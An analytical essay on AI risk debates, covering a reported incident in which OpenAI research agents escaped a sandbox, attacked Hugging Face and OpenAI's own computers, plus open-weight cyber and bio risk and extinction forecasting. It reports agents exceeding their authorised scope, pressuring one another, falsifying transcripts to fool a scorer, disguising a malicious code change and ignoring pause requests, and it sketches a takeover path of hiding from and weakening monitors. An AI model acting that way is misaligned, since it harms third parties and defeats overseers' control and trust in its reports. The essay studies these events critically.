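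Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Adrien Carreira, an employee who helped write the company's technical account, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring what it could do, somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026). Both may well be right, but their views don't help much in deciding whether the break-ins were bad engineering or loss of control. Delangue was talking about OpenAI's people, and most warnings about loss of control, including Russell's example of the coffee robot, don't depend on the machine being malicious.

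### The case for calling it loss of control

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", evidence that without proper safeguards capable agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". That is close to what people ordinarily mean by losing control. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, goes much further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She writes that the July incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the typical known case of cheating six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test so that its program would pass.

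She imagines that, from there, events go roughly as follows. Agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, which she thinks they will probably be able to do within six months. They weaken the systems meant to find it and draw in newer, more capable models. The company hands over more and more of its work to AI, until the agents control how it builds the next models. By then governments and armies depend on those models, so the agents could seize real power.

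Each step is possible, but the 50% is a guess about how far the agents still have to go, which nobody knows how to measure. The remaining steps may also be much harder than the ones already taken, because agents would have to stay hidden for months from people who are now looking for them. Cotra concedes that the July agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky. She thinks they easily could have been if they had wanted to fool people rather than a scorer, which is plausible but untested.

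### Did anyone ask them to do it?

LeCun is partly right, because OpenAI did ask the agents to hack. But it asked them to exploit a particular flaw in a particular program, and told them that other approaches would fail. Nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face, and many of them noted that doing so was out of scope. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then added "Yet goal solution."

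Some agents gave up their assigned tasks instead of doing exactly what OpenAI had asked. They volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help other agents they were never supposed to meet cheat on theirs. In another case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent then carried on as if it had permission.

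LeCun could make the weaker claim that the agents were doing what OpenAI had trained them to do. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and it found that training had rewarded some similar kinds of cheating. The claim is probably true, and it rules out any mysterious awakening. But Russell and Bengio have been describing this problem for years, in which a machine pursues the score it was trained on in ways its makers did not want. Other agents on the same model saw the message board and did not join in, and one of them called the activity "clearly unethical", so the behaviour was not inevitable.

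### What OpenAI could have known

The record supports LeCun most strongly on prevention. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the missed signals, which OpenAI sets out in detail:

| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged notes and reached the internet during training | A team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance |
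| 27 June | Probed the internal network during a test | Staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4 to 6 July | Brought down an internal server they had taken over | Took the server offline, blocked the known routes and replaced it |
| 7 to 8 July | Built a new message board and got back onto the internet | Had approved the restart of the tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
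| 19 to 20 July | Took control of a cluster of OpenAI's own computers | Investigated an alarm, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

OpenAI already had software that checks agents' reasoning for misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT. Both estimates may be somewhat optimistic because OpenAI made them after studying the incident. Even after a hundredfold fall, a few attempts would remain among tens of thousands of agents, and in July one agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others within hours. Still, these findings suggest that OpenAI could have done more to prevent or limit the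 break-in.

"Horribly designed" is a little unfair. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. But the sandbox gave them access to a server connected to the internet, and a reader of Cotra's essay reasonably asked why OpenAI had not used computers with no connection at all.

### Did the agents hide what they were doing?

Some agents tried to hide what they had done, though apparently not from people. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7% managed to falsify a transcript, in small and obvious tests. Where agents explained their reasons, they were trying to fool the scorer. They left their written reasoning unaltered, although it revealed the whole plan.

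This makes the concealment less sinister than it first sounds, but it offers little reassurance to whoever supervises the next agents, because people read the same transcripts the scorer would have read. At least one agent also proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code with a harmless-looking description, whose likely reader was a person or one of the company's own tools. The investigators found no large-scale falsification, but they cannot rule it out, because good falsification is hard to detect.

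### Whether repairs were enough

OpenAI first repaired the sandbox on 5 and 6 July, but agents found another way out about two days later. If a leaky sandbox was the only cause, that repair should have ended the problem. After Hugging Face shut them out, agents turned to OpenAI's own network, and some that ran on a different unreleased model regained access with material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI made much more thorough changes after 20 July, and the failure of the first repair is little evidence of whether those changes worked.

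The UK AI Security Institute's trials separate the two explanations better, because the networks were simulated and the results did not depend on a leak. GPT-6 Astra, running without its cyber filters, still attacked targets outside its task, and did so much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that the tendency comes partly from the model and can be stronger in a more capable one. In late September OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). LeCun can fairly point out that the company found the fault and held the model back, as he has always said people would. But the fault was in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI found it more than two months after it began rebuilding its sandboxes. Researchers quoted in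 Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

### Preventable and out of control

An incident that people could have prevented can still be a loss of control. If a train runs away because the operator skipped the brake inspection, the accident was preventable and the train was out of control. Most people who warn about loss of control also think it is preventable.

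Whether the July incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. It meets a loose definition because OpenAI did not stop the agents in time to protect Hugging Face. The *International AI Safety Report* requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and in this case there was one. OpenAI began stopping the tests soon after the alarm on 19 July and had shut down the research model completely by 25 July.

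LeCun can have "zero concerns" about "preventable" break-ins only if he also believes that companies will actually prevent them. In 2023 he said people were not stupid enough to give great power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes. He now says that a leading company's sandboxes were horribly designed and that many of its competitors do not understand security. That is a reason for more concern, at least until the companies improve. His best reply is that this was one of the survivable mistakes he expects engineers to learn from, which has been true so far.

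### What the incidents leave open about extinction

The break-ins are evidence for two of the three conditions that the *International AI Safety Report* lists for severe loss of control. Some agents can undermine human control, and some tend to do so when they are stuck. But a program that cheats recklessly on tests would have produced much the same record as an early version of a system that could take over the world, so the break-ins should raise the estimated chance of further break-ins much more than the estimated chance of extinction.

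The agents also had weaknesses that would matter in a takeover. They ran on OpenAI's computers. Early on 12 July, a large group of them stopped at once for reasons the investigators could not determine, and the attack lost its main coordinators and faded. The agents also got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. The investigators describe no motives beyond cheating on the test and helping other agents. The scope that METR and OpenAI had agreed for the investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

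## Whether releasing the weights adds to the danger

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on two of OpenAI's closed models, so the break-in is not evidence that open weights are dangerous. LeCun's arguments about cats and turbojets are about AI in general and don't establish that open weights are safe. If AI could help someone cause a catastrophe, anyone deciding whether to publish a model's weights would need to know how much more likely publishing would make it, given what people can already do without those weights.

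### Marginal risk in six steps

That addition is the marginal risk, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for estimating it. Their 25 authors include Narayanan, Lazar and Meta's Joelle Pineau. In its simplest form:

marginal risk = risk with the open model − risk without it

How much danger a release adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a year with older tools, 130 once they can also trick closed models into helping, and 150 after a developer publishes an open model. The release adds 50 attacks compared with older tools alone, but only 20 compared with older tools and closed models together. If similar open models are already available, one more may add almost nothing. Each developer can then truthfully say that its own release changed little, even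 if the releases together changed a lot.

The method has six steps, which Kapoor and colleagues applied to the automated search for flaws in software:

1. *Name the threat.* Attackers, from lone hackers to governments, use a model to find flaws they can exploit.
2. *Describe the existing risk.* Attackers have long had free tools that search for flaws. They need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
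3. *Describe the existing defences.* Organisations protect their networks in layers, search their own software and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. *Look for evidence that open models add risk.* In early 2024 the authors knew of no malicious users who had succeeded with an open model. They also doubted that closed developers could reliably spot misuse, because an attacker and a software owner make much the same requests.
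5. *Ask how easily defenders can respond.* They can use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems.
6. *State the assumptions.* Defenders keep their access to the best tools and use them, and better models do not greatly shift the balance towards attackers.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. The method does not always favour open models, though. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found a considerable marginal risk and no easy defence. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly covered some of the steps. Those six studies had therefore not shown an added risk, but this does not prove that the added risk was small.

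### How far open models trail closed ones

The cyber analysis is now more than two years old, and open models have improved enormously since. How much they add to the danger depends partly on how far they trail the best closed models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model with similar abilities and no safeguards.

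The institute gave the models 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated company network to attack in 32 steps. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports its own tests in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The research institute Epoch AI lists its own estimates in *Open-weight models*.

| Estimate | Ability | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best since January | 4 months on average |
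| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. The October estimate is a reason not to assume it will keep narrowing. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although some private tests may overstate it if hosting companies run open models badly.

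In a joint test with the British institute, CAISI (2026) found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which came out in July, reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and the attacker started inside it, so the result is evidence of danger to small, badly protected organisations more than to a bank.

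These comparisons probably understate how useful an open model is to a criminal. CAISI tested the American models with the companies' outer safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. A criminal who can't get past the safeguards may find a weaker model that follows harmful instructions more useful, and it may also cost less. UK AISI estimated that a long run on the simulated network cost $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

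### Safeguards and missing abilities

The main safeguard included in a model's released weights is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. UK AISI says people can often reverse it easily, as they did with Llama 2. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused the institute's tasks, but the testers overcame these refusals by asking again a few times.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests that CAISI gave it. It refused none of ten tasks that had no obviously criminal purpose but involved building working attacks from known flaws. The testers used only prompts and did not try to remove the refusal training, so they describe their results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

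Developers can also try to leave the dangerous ability out. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Adding an ability the model never learned is harder than undoing a refusal, because it takes suitable training data and computing power. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, calls the approach a good balance but says no method can eliminate the risk. Leaving the ability out also makes the model less useful to defenders, because finding a flaw in order to fix it takes many of the same skills as finding one to exploit.

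### What attackers have done with them

In 2024 the fourth step revealed no successful attackers. By October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike had reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. The Taiwanese firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing tasks to AI. But OODA Loop's *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* notes that the researchers could not always tell which model a group had used. The groups may also have grown more active for other reasons. There is now good evidence that attackers use open models, but weaker evidence of how many attacks would not have happened without them.

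An experiment by Epoch AI illustrates the added danger. Open-source developers often publish a fix before users receive the update, and an attacker who reads the fix can work out what was broken. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes in the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had already found and fixed the flaws, so getting the better model before attackers did would not have helped them protect users, who needed the update sooner.

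In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, later wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights had leaked. He thought GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level, with little public evidence of much change. He had to reconsider after a wave of critical flaws in widely used software that people named "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

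He is right that events could test the warnings of disaster, and nothing so far resembles the collapse of the internet. But GLM-5.3 is a poor test of what an April leak would have done. Z.AI released the model's weights in August, after defenders had been given four months to work with Mythos and Z.AI itself had warned organisations about flaws. If the delay helped, the mild outcome is partly evidence for keeping the strongest models closed at first.

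### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

Supporters of open models have a strong example of their own from July. After the attack on its servers, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. Its security team first sent the logs to leading closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

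The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and reconstructed the attack in hours, rather than the days it would normally have expected. The team did not have to send any stolen passwords or attacker data outside. GLM-5.2 was useful because it rarely refuses to work on attack code, which is much the same reason CAISI had marked it down.

The episode shows that strict safeguards can hurt defenders, a harm that estimates of marginal risk leave out. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks. The episode is weaker evidence that open models help defenders more than attackers overall, because GLM-5.2 helped with the investigation but Hugging Face did not claim that it had stopped the intrusion. A closed developer could also approve security teams in advance and give them a less restricted model, as Anthropic does for selected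 organisations with Mythos Preview. That would help companies that apply before an attack, but many small ones won't, and some will not want to send their logs to anyone. Hugging Face itself drew the modest lesson that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own machines, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, went further, writing that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). This applies the marginal-risk argument to closed models, and it has some force. Once anyone can download GLM-5.2, a refusal by an equally capable American model mainly stops people who do not bother to download it. The argument does not apply to tasks that only the newest closed models can do.

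Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the risk-assessment group SaferAI, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. They may both be right about the organisations they have in mind, since a company with its own security engineers can start using a new model at once, while a hospital may wait months for a supplier to update a scanner.

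### The same steps for a pathogen

In biology, the threat is that a person or small group uses a model to make and release a dangerous pathogen. The existing risk is small but real. Much of the relevant information is public, but few people have tried, and most of them failed. Defences include checks on synthetic DNA orders, public health services and the difficulty of the laboratory work.

Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that an open model that repeats what is on the internet adds little danger. They cited two studies in which having a language model did not significantly improve people's access to the information they would need. They also suspected that information was not the main obstacle. These conclusions were sensible for the models of the time, but a model that can work out why an experiment failed is much more useful to a novice than one that can only recite a textbook.

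The 2026 evidence on open models is thin. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. But the test did not measure whether the answers were correct, so it shows how readily the model answered, not how much its answers would help.

Biology also differs from computing at the fifth step. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within hours, but a new vaccine takes much longer to develop, manufacture and give to billions of people. Even if an open model helped researchers and attackers equally, the attackers might finish first. The marginal risk of open models in biology is poorly known, and a mistake about it could do far more harm than a mistake about browser flaws.

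### Amodei's case for testing

Amodei relied on this difference in a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website. Technology companies had just published their letter supporting open weights, in which they accepted that open models carry distinct risks. Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

He said his main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military domination or repression. Whether it published the weights would not matter, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army. His second fear was misuse and badly aligned models, and he thought open weights might well be riskier in this respect because developers can't monitor or withdraw them. But banning American companies from using Chinese models would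 not help, since those companies are unlikely to be the attackers.

He asked instead for tighter controls on chips going to China, action against companies that use the outputs of stronger models on an industrial scale to train their own, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite "at least as likely". He wrote that tests before release, not assumptions, should settle such questions. His colleague Guillaume Princen made a stronger claim that autumn, saying that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*.

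Amodei does not explain in his statement what should happen to a model that fails the test. A closed developer could add filters, restrict access and try again, but an open developer cannot rely on those measures, so it would have to remove the ability or keep the weights private. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander notes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Amodei praised only the open models without them. A law that applied the same test to everyone could therefore stop the release of the strongest open models without banning all open weights. That might be justified, but supporters of open models have good reason to ask about it.

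Sacks objects to all mandatory testing. He calls it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicts long queues and an advantage for China, which he says would not adopt the same rules (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026)). Amodei concedes that tests would have to be global to be effective, but he thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten it too.

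### Waiting for the first serious harm

In an August 2026 essay, Alexander says that fighting open weights now would be a mistake, even though he doubts they can last. He expects criminals with open models, unlike a superintelligent AI, to do moderate harm before they can do enormous harm. Governments hate paying to prevent a disaster, he argues, but react strongly after the first small one. He concludes that campaigners should save their limited influence for dangers where waiting would leave it too late to act. On open weights, he thinks they should state their predictions honestly and otherwise leave the matter alone.

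He applies this even to biological weapons. He says the median death toll on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents by non-state groups is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and he expects that an attack with two deaths would be enough to make governments ban everything.

Alexander identifies the main weakness himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody might attempt an attack between the first point and the second. Going from twice to about a thousand times as effective takes nine doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is three years; at one a month, it is nine months. If attempts are independent and happen on average *r* times a year, the chance of none in *T* years is e^(−rT):

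| Average rate of attempts | No attempt in 3 years | No attempt in 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| One every five years | 55% | 86% |
| One a year | 5% | 47% |
| Three a year | Less than 0.1% | 11% |

Nobody knows the real rates, but the argument works only if attempts are frequent or progress is slow. People must also notice that AI was involved, and an attack that kills nobody may not alarm them much. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attempts more common as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone will get governments' attention. More frequent attempts would improve the odds of a warning, as in the lower rows of the table. The second reply depends on governments treating a wave of hacking as a reason to restrict models that are good at biology.

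A ban also cannot recall weights. If the warning arrives when the best open model makes attacks 30 times as effective, everyone who has downloaded that model keeps it. The policy works only if the first harm comes well before the release of a model too dangerous to have in circulation. Alexander's first small disaster might also turn out to be a large one. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines what mistakes might lead to such an attack and notes that government AI institutes now treat one as a credible concern.

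### The dispute without extinction

Almost none of the argument over open weights depends on whether AI could wipe out humanity. Kapoor and colleagues set takeover aside as speculative in a footnote, and still found considerable danger in one kind of open model. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* defends open weights because restrictions would threaten innovation and liberty, which it considers the greater risk at present. Alexander fears a takeover, but he thinks open weights add little to that danger because the strongest models are closed and about six months ahead.

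Someone who dismisses extinction as science fiction therefore still has to decide whether a hospital can install updates before criminals exploit the flaws they fix, and what to do about a model that might help a novice grow a virus. Chinese developers have been making such decisions for ordinary security reasons. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a point where "it's actually possible to do harm". Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, released the latest one without its weights. The Chinese government's draft export ban covers AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

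## The claim that extinction warnings are not science

Governments can regulate open weights without taking a view on extinction, but they still have to decide how seriously to take repeated warnings that AI may kill everyone. Many sceptics say governments should ignore these warnings because they are not science. AI has never wiped out a species, so there are no past cases to count. People who expect it to wipe out humanity disagree about how, and when critics rebut one story, another takes its place. It is also unclear what would prove them wrong. If a model misbehaves in a test, they treat that as confirmation, and if it behaves well, they say it may be hiding its intentions. A government should have a better reason than these warnings for restricting what people may build or publish.

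### Huang's 0%

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. Huang replied that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that such predictions were "not grounded in science", according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. When the podcaster Ezra Klein asked him a few days later about Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse, Huang said, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Scribner (2026) points out in *Enough predictions* that Hinton had himself called such estimates a "wild guess".

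But zero is also an estimate, and Huang cited no research for it. In conversation, "0%" usually means "too small to bother about", and 2030 is close, so many people who worry about later decades could agree with him. Literal zero is much harder to defend, because no evidence could ever raise it. People update a probability by multiplying it by a factor that reflects the new evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero.

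If humanity survives to 2031, that will be only weak evidence for Huang's forecast of 0% over a rival forecast of 10%. Survival is certain under the first and 90% likely under the second, so someone who finds them equally credible today should then raise the probability she gives Huang's forecast from 50% to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.9), or about 53%. Huang also told Klein that the doomers' track record was "literally horrible". That is a fair complaint about anyone who confidently predicted a disaster by a date that has passed, but a weak one about someone who gave a 10% chance.

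Huang makes a more defensible argument that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" instead of "hypothetical, theoretical harm". Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism*, reports that he said this at a G20 event earlier that month. But hypothetical harms can quickly become actual. In 2023, it was hypothetical that agents would escape from a test and attack a company, but this happened in July 2026. Eight days after the CBS interview aired, Nvidia launched software to keep agents within their authority, and said the software could have stopped the Hugging Face break-in.

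### Three ways to get a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor made a more careful case in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that nobody has an estimate of the risk reliable enough to justify burdensome laws, though they don't claim that the risk is zero. Their main example of such a law is a restriction on open models. They consider three ways of estimating the risk.

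The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. This requires a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but we cannot learn from any of these whether anyone can build a superintelligent machine or control it. Counting the deaths AI has already caused would not help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal expects that method to give a very low probability of extinction, but only for current technology. The lack of precedent therefore does not support Huang's figure of zero.

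The second way is to calculate the probability from a model of how the world works. Scientists can do this for asteroids. They have observed enough small impacts, thousands of them, to work out how frequency falls with size and extend the pattern to impacts nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust would ruin agriculture worldwide. Scientists can therefore estimate the probability of an unprecedented event if they have a theory to work from, but there is none for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it to the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions far shakier than those about asteroids, and even a correct estimate would not tell us whether people could control such an AI.

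The remaining basis for estimating the risk is judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the same kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

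A good track record can be a reason to trust someone's judgement, but they argue that track records are not a good guide for very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Showing reliably that the other is better would take about 100 million forecasts on an ordinary mix of questions.

The figure is so large because only one question in 100 in their example concerns a rare event. Suppose instead that both forecasters predict 1,000 events that each have a one-in-a-million chance. Almost certainly, none will happen. The forecaster who says 1% for each expects about ten. If she were right, the chance that none happened would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, so her mistake would be obvious. It is therefore easier to detect when someone exaggerates rare risks than they suggest. But nobody knows which rare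 events are similar enough to human extinction from AI to be a fair test, so the reference class problem remains.

### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that forecasts of extinction are probably too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it, and because a common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens. They do not examine reasons the forecasts might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That is a sensible rule for making laws but a poor way to estimate the risk, because checking for errors in only one direction misses any in the other.

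They also write that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* the risk. One of their readers objected that the uncertainty applies to this claim too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know which policies raise it. Another reader asked what a p(doom) estimate assumes about policy. Someone might say 1% because she expects governments to act, but 10% if they did nothing, so her low number would not be an argument against acting.

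Governments sometimes act on dangers that have no past cases and no sound probability estimate. In 1969, NASA quarantined the Apollo 11 astronauts for three weeks in case they had brought microbes back from the Moon. It dropped the practice after Apollo 14, once lunar samples had shown no sign of life. An article in Lawfare cites aviation, where US regulators approve a new aircraft before it flies. But regulators know far more about how aircraft fail than anyone knows about AI. The quarantine is the closer precedent, but because it was cheap and temporary and confined only a few volunteers, it supports modest precautions against AI much better than it supports a ban.

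### Expected loss at 0%, 0.1% and 5%

Suppose that extinction would kill eight billion people, and that a policy costing $1 trillion would reduce its probability by a tenth. Suppose also that governments are willing to spend $1 million to save a life, much less than US agencies assume. The expected benefit of the policy is then

probability × 0.1 × 8 billion × $1 million

| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths without the policy | Expected deaths avoided | Benefit minus cost |
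|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | −$1 trillion |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 800,000 | −$0.2 trillion |
| 5% | 400 million | 40 million | +$39 trillion |

The policy is worth its cost if the probability is above 0.125%. The superforecasters' median is about three times that, but at least a quarter of them gave a figure close to zero. The decision therefore depends on a difference that nobody can measure, as Narayanan and Kapoor say. It also depends on whether the policy works. If the policy instead raised the risk by a tenth, it would do more damage the higher the risk was, and at a risk of 5% it would cost $41 trillion.

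The calculation counts only people alive now. If humanity survives for as long as the Earth remains habitable, perhaps 10¹⁶ people could still be born. A policy that lowered the risk of extinction by one in ten billion would then save an expected million lives. Nobody could check such a claim, so a campaigner could make it for a ban on open weights or chess programs, and an opponent could claim the opposite with equal confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward is reason enough to believe in God. The economist James Broughel warns against "Pascal's mugging" (Broughel, in *Rules for Robots*). In the story behind that phrase, an unarmed mugger persuades his victim to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward that he might be able to deliver.

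This objection is a good reason to ignore a one-in-ten-billion chance, but not a 0.1% or 5% chance. Homeowners insure against fires that have well under a 1% chance of happening in any given year. To use the objection against someone who puts the risk at 5%, a sceptic has to show that the risk is tiny, not just that it is unknown.

An average can also hide what a person believes. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the risk is 0.01% and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 30%. Her average is about 3%, although she thinks the risk is probably negligible. Finding out which figure is right would be far more useful to her than refining the average. Bates similarly warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude.

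Policymakers also don't have to rely on probabilities. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence and that experts' guesses may be the best available, but recommends other tools for dealing with uncertainty. One simple approach is to look for policies that do some good whether the risk is large or small.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor propose instead

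*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls a risk "speculative" if the true risk may be zero and research could find out. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further observations ruled this out. The paper also classes catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, as speculative.

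The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, objects to creating such a category and then giving it low priority (*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*). The asteroid example partly supports this objection, because astronomers treated the 2% as a reason to look harder. Narayanan and Kapoor do want more research on AI risks, but they consider misalignment much less important than harms such as inequality and surveillance.

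"AI as Normal Technology" argues that companies would catch a badly aligned system early, because it would have to perform reliably on minor tasks before anyone gave it important ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took access that nobody had given them, so this safeguard is weaker than it looked in 2025.

They mainly propose resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm wherever it comes from. They suggest early warning systems, whistleblower protections, more technical expertise in government and help for defenders who want to use AI. These measures would be useful whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or a superintelligence.

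Narayanan and Kapoor think open models help if AI remains an ordinary technology, because they spread power and give defenders better tools. But they concede that open models could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to encourage open models cautiously and be ready to change course, although a change would affect only future releases.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) explains when governments may go further. It calls for stronger justification when a measure restricts people before there is clear evidence of harm, falls on people who do not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order against publishing weights would do all three. A law that required tests before release would at least go through a legislature. The paper accepts that well-run voluntary tests could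 give defenders time to prepare.

### Which parts can be tested

Extinction warnings depend on smaller claims that researchers can test, although nobody can run an experiment on extinction itself. Researchers can check whether models deceive their evaluators, take harmful actions nobody requested, or help novices make weapons. Experiments can also address the complaint that good behaviour never counts as evidence against the warnings. Researchers can train a model to hide something and see whether other researchers find it, or compare how models behave when they believe they are being tested and when they don't.

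The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats some of these smaller claims as established. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. In 2025, several developers added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help novices make biological weapons. But the report, which came out months before the July break-ins, said that current systems lacked the abilities needed for severe loss of control. Experts still disagree about whether future systems will have those abilities and how likely the systems are to use them. The report says that governments may adopt useless rules if they act early and leave people unprotected if they wait for proof.

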